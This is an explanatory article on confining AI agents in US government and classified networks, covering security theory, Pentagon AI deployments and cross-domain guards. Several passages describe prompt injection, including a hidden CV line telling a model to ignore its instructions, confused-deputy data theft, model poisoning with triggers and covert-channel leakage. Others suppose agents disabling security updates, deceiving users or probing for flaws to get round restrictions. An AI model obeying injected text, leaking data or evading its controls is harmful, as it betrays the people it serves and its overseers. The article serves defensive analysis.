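# Isolating AI agents in government systems: trusted hardware, classified networks and accreditation

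## What confining a program means, and what AI agents change

In computer security, isolation means running a program so that it can reach only the data, devices and networks its owners have chosen for it. Governments have worked on how to do this since at least the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. They now face the same problem with AI agents, which are language models connected to tools, memory and credentials. Besides writing text, an agent can take actions such as searching a file store, running a program or sending a message.

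In May 2026 the US War Department, as the defence department now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their most advanced AI on its classified networks. That same month six cyber security agencies from five countries signed the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advised organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. One of the six, the National Security Agency, is part of the War Department. Whether both positions can be right depends largely on how well isolation works. Much of the vocabulary for judging isolation comes from two documents more than fifty years old.

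### Lampson's problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) named the problem of how to constrain a program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, started from a commercial case in which a customer wants to run somebody else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. Operating systems could already stop the service from touching files that the customer had not handed over, but the service could still pass the data it was given to its owner. Lampson pointed out that such a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves no evidence.

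His list of leaks begins with obvious ones. The service can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send a message. Less obviously, it can encode data in the amount of its bill, because the owner must receive a copy. It can also alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from how slowly its own work runs.

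One leak uses file locks, on a system that refuses to open a file that another program already has open. The service opens a file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero. The service owner's program tries to open the same file and learns the bit from whether the attempt fails. Two more files work as clocks, one to announce that a bit is ready and the other to acknowledge it. The service can eventually leak all of the customer's data this way without writing to any file.

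Lampson sorted the leaks by the kind of channel they use. Storage channels are places where the service can write data that an outsider can later read, and he included the lock trick among them. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are meant to carry information but can carry more than they should. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, were never meant to carry information.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop every leak. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical" because it would also ban routine requests to the operating system, which can leak too. In his workable version, the program must keep no information from one use to the next. Any program it calls must be either trusted or confined, and the operating system must be trusted because nothing can confine it. The customer must determine what goes into each legitimate or covert channel, much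 as a buyer fills in the price on a purchase order and the vendor can only accept or refuse it. The operating system enforces this for covert channels by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk traffic. If this adds too much overhead, the customer can accept a limit on the rate of leakage instead.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a claim that a program is confined covers only the channels somebody has thought of.

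### The reference monitor

Lampson's scheme leans on an operating system that deserves the customer's trust. A panel working for the US Air Force had asked a year earlier what could justify such trust, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported its answer. The panel worried about a malicious user: somebody with a legitimate account who can write and run any program he likes. Against him it proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. It set three requirements:

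- the mechanism must be tamperproof;
- it must always be invoked;
- it must be small enough that people can analyse and test it completely.

The mechanism must be small enough to analyze completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two requirements. The panel applied the requirements to a Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III itself is counted as the mechanism, it had 200,000–300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and attackers in several exercises had already broken into it.

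The panel gave little weight to "tiger team" exercises as proof of safety. They can find flaws, but a team's failure to break in leaves the security of the system unknown. The same reservation applies to the red-team tests that developers now run on agents.

Engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The panel's concept assumed that the system had correctly identified its users, that guards and locks protected the machines, that the communication lines were safe and that the hardware worked.

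### No reading up, no writing down

A monitor also needs a policy to enforce. For classified data the standard one comes from D. Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor to the US government. In their model every program and every file has a level, made up of a classification *c* and a set *K* of categories, which are subject areas with restricted access. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

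(c₁, K₁) dominates (c₂, K₂) when c₁ ≥ c₂ and K₁ ⊇ K₂

A program may read a file only if the program's level dominates the file's. It may write to a file only if the file's level dominates the program's. For a program working at the secret level, with categories left aside, that gives:

- It may read an unclassified file, but not a top-secret one.
- It may add to a top-secret file, but not to an unclassified one.

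Bell (1974) explains the rule on writing in *Secure Computer Systems*. A program that has a secret file open for reading and an unclassified file open for writing could copy from the first into the second. The unclassified file's label would then no longer match its contents, and the system would have lost control of the secret without any record of it. The rule therefore forbids a program from having both files open in this way, even if it copies nothing.

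The earlier version of the model treated every program as a possible copier. Bell's revision exempts trusted subjects, provided someone shows that they will never mix levels in this way. Any tool that moves data from a higher level to a lower one needs this exemption. Nobody yet knows how to show this for a language model, so under these rules an agent that has read secret material stays at secret.

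Lampson's list shows a gap in the rules. The rules govern files and devices, but as Sandhu noted in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, they do not cover information that flows through covert channels.

Anderson's panel hoped for single machines that could safely hold data at several classification levels, and thought its plan might save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running the Air Force's classified systems. The American government mostly kept building separate networks. It sorts secrets into three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The military's NIPRNet connects to the internet through monitored gateways and carries unclassified traffic, including controlled unclassified information (CUI), which the government may not freely release. SIPRNet carries data up to secret. JWICS carries top-secret data and the most closely held intelligence.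 A parallel scale of impact levels grades cloud services by the data they may hold. IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data and IL6 covers secret data. The department now also uses IL7, a term Breaking Defense (2026) described as semi-official, for a tier above IL6.

### One task, followed through an agent

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into six components. A slightly different division, into five parts, is more useful for isolation. The model only takes in text and produces text. The runtime is an ordinary program that feeds text to the model and carries out the requests that come back. Tools are the things the agent can operate, such as a database, a mail system or a command line. Memory holds notes between sessions. Credentials are the passwords and digital tokens that let the agent into other systems.

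Suppose a logistics officer asks an agent to find overdue orders for helicopter parts and chase the suppliers.

1. The runtime joins the officer's request, its standing instructions and any notes from memory into one text and sends it to the model. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, all of that text leaves the organisation here.
2. The model replies with a request to search the orders database. The runtime logs in with the officer's credentials and runs the search. The search terms may now sit in the database's logs, where its administrators can read them.
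3. Records come back with suppliers' e-mails attached, and the runtime adds them to the model's text. Nothing leaves at this step, but an outsider's words have come in.
4. The model writes a short script to compare delivery dates, and the runtime runs it. The script can open any file or network connection that the machine allows, with no further request to a tool.
5. The agent e-mails the suppliers. The officer asked for this exit, and like Lampson's bill it can carry more than it should.
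6. The runtime saves a note to memory. A later session, perhaps on behalf of a different user, will read it.
7. The officer receives a summary, and may paste it anywhere. Meanwhile the timing and volume of all this activity are visible to anyone who shares the machine or watches the network.

Step 6 breaks Lampson's first condition, that a confined program must remember nothing. Step 4 defeats safety products that inspect only the agent's requests to its tools. The script bypasses these products, so their check is not always invoked.

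*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) responds by running the entire agent inside a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and moving the check out to a reference monitor at its edge. Tool requests and the agent's own scripts look the same there, because both arrive as file operations or network requests. The design treats the connection to the model's vendor as internal, assuming that the vendor does not collude with the attacker. Running the model inside the boundary removes the need for that assumption, and it is the only option on a network with no route to the vendor.

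### What is different about agents

Much of the old theory still applies to AI agents. Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program, and Anderson's panel assumed an attacker who could write any code, so both already covered an agent that writes a script. The harder problems begin at step 3.

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent it by marking which part of a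 query is data, because the database engine never executes that part. A language model can't enforce such a mark, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and instructions and data are both just text. Training and labelling make an attack less likely to work, but David C thinks it may never be possible to rule one out.

Injection matters more because the officer's agent holds the officer's credentials. If a supplier's e-mail contains an instruction to send back the complete order list and the agent follows it, every access check passes. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a procurement agent with access to finance, e-mail and contracts. In their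 example, an attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because every action came from a trusted identity.

One remedy that David C passes on is to limit the agent's privileges, whenever it processes someone's text, to those that person would have. The rule is simple but restrictive. After reading a supplier's e-mail, the officer's agent could do only what the supplier could do, which excludes most of its job.

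Hempel and colleagues measured this trade-off. They separate confinement, which ensures that no effect gets out unless the monitor releases it, from authorisation, which decides what to release. When a written policy cannot settle a case, their monitor holds the action back and, where possible, lets the agent continue with a private copy or a stand-in reply. A second language model or a person then decides whether to release the action before it becomes irreversible. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in an agent's tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did with no defence. A stricter setting, which refused every action the policy did not allow, stopped no more attacks and let the agent finish only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The drop to 2.7% is a large improvement, but it is a poor basis for a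 guarantee on a secret network, because an attacker who can keep sending e-mails needs to succeed only once.

Their confinement claim is much stronger than this. It holds even if the agent is wholly hostile, but it assumes that the virtual machine does not break, and it excludes covert channels. Those assumptions are less safe with agents. Lampson's dishonest service could use only the tricks its programmer had built in, whereas an agent can look for a weakness while it runs, test it, and try another. An agent may also weaken security without an attacker's involvement. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

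Limiting a covert channel's capacity also protects less than it used to. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that a capable sender will use whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact it has, so a very small leak can still do great harm. The argument is theoretical and requires a receiver who knows what to look for, but it is easy to think of an example, such as a single yes or no about a military operation.

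### Three aims that go by one name

People use "isolated" to mean different things when they describe a system. Lampson distinguished these meanings in his introduction. He assumed it was known how to run an untrusted program safely, set aside the problem of protecting the service from its customer, and focused on leakage. The same division applies to agents as follows.

| Aim | Suspect party | Usual means | What stays open |
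|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the agent and its data from the host | Whoever operates the machine, such as a cloud company's staff | Trusted execution environments: processor features that keep running code in encrypted memory | Anything the agent itself sends out |
| Protect the host and network from the agent | The agent, or whoever has injected instructions into it | Virtual machines, reference monitors, narrow credentials | The operator can read all that the agent handles |
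| Keep classified data inside | Anyone or anything with a path out, including honest users who make mistakes | Separate networks, one-way links, devices that inspect outgoing data | Damage and snooping within the network |

A design can give strong protection on one row and none on another. Encrypted memory keeps a cloud company's engineers from reading the officer's order list, but the agent can still e-mail the list to a supplier. A network with no internet connection keeps the list inside. An injected agent there can still delete it, or show it to a colleague who has the right clearance but no need to see it.

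The aims can also conflict. Hempel and colleagues include the host machine in their trusted computing base, so an operator who turned hostile could switch their monitor off. Encrypting the agent's memory would keep that operator out, but it would also prevent an honest operator from looking inside the agent for signs of trouble. The honest operator could then observe only what crosses the boundary.

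## Frontier models on the Pentagon's classified networks

The American military brings commercial language models onto its classified networks by installing a copy there. A cloud company runs data centres that have no connection to the internet and are staffed only by people with security clearances. The model's maker supplies the weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves, and the cloud company runs the model on site. This separation from the internet, called an air gap, is meant to stop spies, faulty programs and careless users from letting classified data out. In the helicopter-parts example, it would close the agent's first exit, because the officer's request and the related files would no longer travel to a vendor's servers.

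The fullest public description of the design comes from a lawsuit that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed against the War Department in March 2026 after the department banned the company's products. The case depended partly on what a model's maker can still do once its model runs on a classified network.

### From one supplier to eight

By public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to run inside American classified systems. Scientific American reported that Anthropic made it available in late 2024 on a platform run by the defence software company Palantir, which could hold data classified up to secret. Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the underlying software and cloud, according to German's *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, also through partners' platforms.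 Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among its uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). A year later Claude was reportedly still the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

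The arrangement broke down over contract terms. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. War Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal category for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified use the same day.

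In May the department announced deals with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the AI developer Reflection, and then added Oracle, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*. The deals cover both classified tiers, IL6 and IL7. Some of the companies make models, while others mainly sell chips or cloud computing. At the time it was unclear when the models would reach the classified networks, or what the department would use them for.

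Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The work on Maven, Palantir's system for the military, had moved months earlier. Michael thought relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier can fall behind. A federal court had ruled for Anthropic in August but left the department free to choose its vendors, and a second case over the designation was still before an appeals court.

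A source close to Palantir told reporters for Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it is simple to take one model out and install another. Getting the replacement through security reviews and reworking everything that users have built around the old model take longer. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, warned that people who had learned to catch Claude's mistakes would keep looking for those while the new model made different ones.

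### How a model and its updates get in

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains the clearest account of how Claude crossed the gap. In outline:

1. Anthropic trains a model and gives it to the department or to one of its main contractors. Its role in deployment ends there.
2. The cloud provider and the department test the model. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, though it answers questions and requests.
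3. If the results satisfy them, officials approve the model for operational use.
4. The installed model stays as it is. Anthropic cannot alter it, and the model does not learn from use.
5. To change it, Anthropic must train a new model, which replaces the old one completely and goes through the same tests.

These facts come mainly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He also described the system as "air-gapped" and run by an outside contractor, according to the news site AIChief. Anthropic had an obvious interest in claiming that it could not interfere, but the government had strong reason to dispute this and offered no evidence against it.

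The government's position moved towards Anthropic's. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and he repeated the warning to the court on 17 March. A week later he wrote only about the risk from model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers argued that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and that the danger was a poisoned new version of Claude.

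Poisoning means training a model to behave normally until a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, makes it do something else. The worry is reasonable in general, because tests of the kind the department runs only sample a model's behaviour and will miss the poisoning if the sample omits the trigger. Anderson's panel objected to break-in exercises for the same reason. The department could not show that the worry applied to Anthropic in particular. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the court observed that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update unnoticed. The eight companies that replaced Anthropic pose the same risk, spread over more suppliers.

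Fixed weights help security because the model that officials tested is the model that runs. But if somebody discovers a new kind of prompt injection that works on the model, the copy on the classified network stays vulnerable until a successor has been trained, tested and approved, unless the software around the model can block the attack.

The software around the model changes much more often than the model itself, because the agent's operating system, runtime, databases and tools all need patches. With no internet connection, staff must carry each patch in on physical media or send it through an approved transfer device. An attacker who has corrupted a supplier can use these deliveries to get in, but delaying them leaves known flaws unpatched. An agent's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, because it depends on the notes in its memory, the documents it reads and the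 tools it can call, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

### What the model's maker can see

On the open internet, Anthropic monitors how people use Claude, and its safeguards detect some harmful activity as it happens and can intervene. Anthropic can do very little of this on a classified network. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores or the prompts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's usage policy for the department "a purely contractual limit". If officials had broken the policy, Anthropic would have had no technical means of finding out.

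Anthropic told a federal appeals court in Washington in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Its control over a model depends on where the model is hosted. In June, after a government directive about foreign users, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all its customers. By its own account, it could not have disabled a copy that it had handed over for a classified network.

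OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement. The company committed to supplying its models only through the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. It would run its own safety software, including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests or answers), and would keep the classifiers updated. Security-cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers would work alongside the government. OpenAI wrote that this arrangement would let it independently verify that nobody used its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

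| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Safety monitoring | A monitor scores prompts but cannot intervene | OpenAI runs and updates its own classifiers |
| What the maker sees | No prompts and no scores | Not specified; cleared staff are "in the loop" |
| Changes after installation | Only by supplying a new model | Updates to the classifiers |
| Limits on use | Contract | Contract, classifiers and cloud-only supply |
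| Basis for the account | A court declaration that the government did not rebut | The company's own description |

OpenAI did not explain how its verification would work across an air gap. If its classifiers flag a secret prompt, the flag is presumably secret too, and only cleared employees could look at either. They could not share the details with uncleared colleagues, so the company's management might have to act knowing only that something was wrong. The terms that now apply are also uncertain. On 2 March OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement. The department's announcement in May covered IL7 as well as IL6, and mentioned only "lawful operational use".

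Under Anthropic's arrangement, the customer had to trust the model it received, but not anything the company did afterwards. OpenAI's arrangement gives the company a continuing role inside the network, with software it can change and staff who can see classified work. This makes misuse by the government easier to detect, and perhaps misbehaviour by the model too, but it also enlarges the trusted computing base. Michael feared that Anthropic had power over a running system, but on paper, OpenAI's arrangement comes closer to granting that power.

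If an agent on a classified network had started deceiving its users, Anthropic would have learned of it only if the Pentagon told the company. A developer that does not know about an incident cannot compare it with incidents elsewhere or correct the next model for it. The Pentagon would have to detect the deception through its own monitoring, and it has published little about how that monitoring works.

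### What an agent can reach inside

In early 2026 Claude was doing less on classified networks than it could. Kahn described it to Scientific American as more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places, summarised large amounts of material, and had no connection to weapons or anything else that acts on the physical world. The department wants more than this, and Tucker (2026) reported on one such project in June in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

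Within the network, a model's access to documents depends on the software that fetches them. The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a library for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. German gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and asks for the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a library that holds only the reports she may read, passes the relevant ones to a commercial model on a secure server, and returns the answer. If she asks about secret agents in China, the search finds nothing, and the model never learned about them in training. Such systems often erase the question and the answer when the session ends.

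This applies the Bell–LaPadula rule on reading. The analyst's categories include Iraq and exclude China, so the program acting for her may not open the China files. The check happens in the library, before the model sees anything, so no prompt can get the model to reveal a document it never received.

The protection weakens if someone trains the model on the secrets. Training mixes the contents of many documents into one set of weights, and nobody can separate out the part that an Iraq analyst may use. The Pentagon has reportedly discussed such training, which is tempting because a model that knows an agency's files thoroughly would be more useful. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, called the choice a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, whose company prepares data for these systems, thinks "compartmentalization goes out the window"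 if models are trained this way.

Retrieval is vulnerable to poor decisions by whoever sets the permissions. An administrator might give an agent one account that can search every library, to avoid managing a separate account for each user. The compartments are then no longer separated, even though the model hasn't changed. An agent that keeps notes between sessions can cause the same problem if another user with different permissions inherits the notes.

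The largest known deployment of agents is outside the classified networks, on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Five months later, according to the War Department, more than 1.3 million people had used it and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model were added on 31 August. All three run on the platform at IL5, below the classified tiers. An official has said the department plans to extend the platform to IL6 and IL7.

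The count of agents is hard to interpret. In September an official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that he could not build agents on it, connect other programs to it or give it access to his inbox, yet the department had been training sailors to build agents in July. Access may differ between offices, or the department may be counting chatbots with saved instructions, which have few tools or none. What is being counted matters for security, because such a chatbot can mislead its user, whereas an agent with a mailbox and a command line can do damage without a user's involvement.

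### What the gap guarantees

An air gap protects against attackers who can reach a system only over the internet. They cannot log in, send commands to an agent or receive what it has found. The vendor cannot read prompts, and a user cannot paste a secret paragraph into a public website from the same machine. This guarantee is much stronger than any measured rate of resistance to prompt injection because it depends on the lack of a connection, not on how the model behaves. It holds only while the gap is complete, and classified networks do exchange data with other networks through guards and one-way links.

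Text written by outsiders still reaches models on classified networks. Intelligence agencies collect millions of foreign documents and messages, and an adversary who expects a model to summarise them can plant instructions in the text. The air gap would prevent an agent that followed those instructions from sending secrets to the adversary, but the agent could still leave an important report out of a summary or describe it falsely. An analyst who trusts the summary may never open the original.

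Isolating a network also does not protect it from people who have legitimate access. A disloyal employee could always read whatever his account allowed, but he had to find the files and read through them himself. An agent can search thousands of files for him and pick out the few that a foreign intelligence service would pay for. Whether he gets more than his job requires then depends on the permissions inside the network.

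Owners have had some excuse for leaving those inner defences weak. If no outsider can reach a server, a known flaw in it looks less urgent, and an update that might break something can wait. This reasoning is sound as long as nothing inside the network is looking for flaws. Software changes at the Pentagon are also slow. Kahn told Scientific American that they can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

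### Mythos inside the classified systems

In 2026 American intelligence agencies let Anthropic's Mythos model look for flaws in their own classified systems. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because of its skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The tests took place under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first.

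The public heard of the exercise from Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June, he claimed that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

Later that month an American official, speaking anonymously, gave the Associated Press a more cautious account, which SecurityWeek published as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official confirmed that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems, some within hours, but said this did not mean the model had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

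A vulnerability is a flaw that might let someone into a system, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be easy or nearly impossible, depending on the system's other protections. The official's correction covers only those hours and leaves open whether Mythos exploited any of the flaws later, so it doesn't flatly contradict Warner. But Warner's account was second-hand and the correction comes from one anonymous person, so neither is strong evidence for a particular degree of damage.

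The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) stressed that the agencies were probing their own defences and that no outsider had broken in. Several facts that would settle how worrying the result is remain undisclosed:

- whether Mythos began with an ordinary user's account, an administrator's account or no account at all;
- whether it had the systems' source code, or worked on live networks or on copies;
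- how much human experts helped it;
- which systems "almost all" refers to, and how serious the flaws were.

The test almost certainly did not defeat the air gap. A model cannot examine a network to which it has no connection, so the testers must have run it inside, or given it access or a copy of the software. It examined the inner defences, which the air gap has given owners an excuse to neglect. The published accounts are consistent with the model producing only a long list of outdated programs, as an ordinary scanner would on most large networks, or with it getting from a junior clerk's account to the names of spies.

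Even the milder one is relevant to agents. The agencies had Mythos search for flaws, but a model of similar ability working as an assistant on the same network would have the same skill and, if it can run code, many of the same opportunities. An injected instruction, a disloyal user, or a task it cannot finish without getting around a restriction could lead it to start looking. An agent as good at this as Mythos could then get through systems on its own where the owners had relied on nobody trying.

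The NSA apparently judged the benefits greater. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the NSA began deploying Mythos in April, and The Next Web reported that the agency had authority in June to continue using the model on classified networks. During those months, the NSA's parent department was removing Anthropic's other models as a supply chain risk. It is unclear whether Michael's 90% figure takes the NSA's use into account.

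### A patch that stopped the NSA's network

Finding flaws helps only if someone repairs them, and the NSA had trouble with repairs in November 2026. On 17 November, NSANet, the network its employees use to exchange classified information, began to fail intermittently. The agency told staff to stagger their arrival at its Maryland headquarters, and by evening it had closed the site to most of them. Managers kept people away even after the network was working again because logging in put the heaviest load on it, as Matishak reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (2026).

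The NSA described the episode as "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" and maintained that its critical capabilities had not suffered. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the failure to patches for PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and said some systems had not come back up properly after patching. Several other sources gave CBS News the same cause, according to its report *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*. The disruption lasted three days, and some buildings were still opening late on Friday, according to Matishak's *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (2026). Administration officials insisted that it was not a cyberattack. Two people familiar with the matter told Matishak that intelligence work at the agency's site in Georgia had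 continued without harm.

If Clayton is right, one of the most closely guarded networks in the country depends on the same common software as an online shop and needs the same repairs. Isolating the network keeps outsiders away from the flaws but doesn't remove them. The outage helps explain the usual caution about patching, since the agency lost most of a working week to a hurried repair. It is not known whether AI found the PHP flaw. But models now find flaws much faster than people did, so administrators of classified networks will more often have to choose between patching quickly, which risks an outage, and waiting, which leaves the flaw within reach of agents and users already inside.

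### The breach of the Air Force's cloud

Ten days after the NSA's trouble began, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud platform. Cloud One combines services from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, and the Air Force uses it to manage personnel data, logistics and maintenance. It also supports a command centre that stores air defence radar data and tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations, according to *US Air Force system hacked* (Sanders, 2026). Nobody has publicly identified the hackers, and no report has linked the breach to an AI agent.

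Accounts of the severity of the Cloud One breach differ widely. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, wrote that it could jeopardise a vast amount of tactical, personnel and logistics data. The next day, a person familiar with the incident told the Associated Press that it was a minor nuisance, that it had not affected any classified or mission-critical system, and that the Pentagon's cyber defence command had dealt with the threat (ABC News, *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*, 2026). The White House's National Security Council was still investigating, and the Air Force would not discuss the details.

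The Associated Press's source said the intrusion happened in early 2026. Reuters reported that the Air Force had discovered it within the past month, during routine work to upgrade the system. If both are correct, the hackers may have had access for most of a year before anyone noticed, and any assurance about what they did not touch depends on how good the logs from those months are.

The episode offers some support for separate networks, because intruders got into a large military cloud but apparently did not reach the classified systems. Other hackers had recently entered an unclassified CIA system and an FBI law enforcement database. This pattern is encouraging but weak evidence, because governments rarely announce breaches of classified networks, so most publicly known incidents would involve unclassified systems even if the separation were failing. Nobody outside the investigation knows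 whether the intruders in Cloud One tried to go further.

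## Guards and one-way links between classified and open networks

To get from an unclassified network to a classified one, an intruder needs a point where data crosses between them. Classified networks need these crossings because software patches, weather data and suppliers' documents come from outside, and orders and reports have to go out. Governments control the crossings with cross-domain solutions, approved devices that check data and pass it between networks of different classification. Engineers call the part that checks the data a guard, the more sensitive network the high side and the other network the low side.

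A guard blocks traffic by default and lets through only what it is set to allow, whereas a firewall allows traffic by default and blocks selected types (Adam, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, 2024). The older way to move data between networks is to carry a disk by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate warned in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) that this also bridges the air gap, usually with weaker checks and poorer records.

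The American requirements for these devices are called Raise the Bar. The NSA first published them in 2018 and updates them every year, according to Green Hills Software, a company that markets products for such systems. They cover every device that protects American classified information and every one that American firms sell for export. The detailed text is on restricted government portals, but the main techniques are public in the Australian guide and in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from NIST, the American standards institute. Nearly thirty of the catalogue's entries are mainly about crossings of this kind.

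### A file going up

Suppose the logistics officer's agent now runs on a secret network, and a helicopter-parts supplier has e-mailed a delivery schedule to the officer's unclassified account. The schedule is a word-processor document with a logo and an embedded spreadsheet. Designs vary, but a typical route to the agent looks like this:

1. A server on the low side accepts the file from a sender it recognises and ends the network connection there. The packets that carried the file go no further, and neither does any attack hidden in the way somebody built them. Engineers call this a protocol break.
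2. A parser works out the file's type from its contents, since anyone can change a filename, and takes the file apart. It pulls out the spreadsheet and treats it as a separate file. If some part is encrypted or in an unknown format, the guard must decode it or refuse it.
3. Filters compare each part with a description of what the guard expects, such as a maximum length and a set of permitted characters. They also look for known malware. Anything that fails stays on the low side.
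4. The guard writes a new document, in a simple standard format, from the parts that passed.
5. A second filter checks the result using different code. NIST gives the example of two filters for JPEG images built on two vendors' software libraries, so that a bug in one is unlikely to exist in the other.
6. The new file crosses a one-way link to a server on the high side, which opens a fresh connection and delivers it.

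Rebuilding the file protects against attacks that nobody has seen before. Malware in a document usually depends on an exact arrangement of bytes that makes the program opening it malfunction. The rebuilt document has the same words and figures but different bytes, so the attack will probably not survive. NIST considers this kind of conversion one of the most effective ways to stop malicious files and many kinds of leak.

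NIST also wants the filters in a single line, because a file might bypass a filter if the path branched. This is the Air Force panel's old requirement that the check always be invoked. The small programs that move a file from one filter to the next do no filtering themselves, which keeps them simple enough to examine.

A guard's checks become less reliable as the data gets more complicated. Engineers can list every valid form of a message with ten fixed fields but not of a word-processor document, so the Australian Signals Directorate recommends allowing as few types of data as possible.

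### One-way hardware

The link in step 6 is a data diode, whose one-way guarantee does not depend on software. In the usual design, a single optical fibre joins the two sides, with only a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. Even an attacker who controlled every computer on both sides could not send data backwards along that fibre, because the receiving end cannot produce light.

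A diode that passes data only from the open network to the classified one keeps secrets in, but malicious files can still enter through it. If the diode is reversed, it keeps attackers out but does nothing to stop secrets from leaving.

Most internet traffic uses TCP, a protocol in which the receiver acknowledges what arrives and the sender repeats whatever went missing. A one-way link has no return path for acknowledgements, so the guard switches to a simpler protocol, such as UDP, that sends data without waiting for a reply. The receiver can detect missing packets from gaps in their numbering, but it cannot request them again. Engineers compensate by sending extra copies or error-correcting data, and by keeping the rate low enough that the receiver never overflows.

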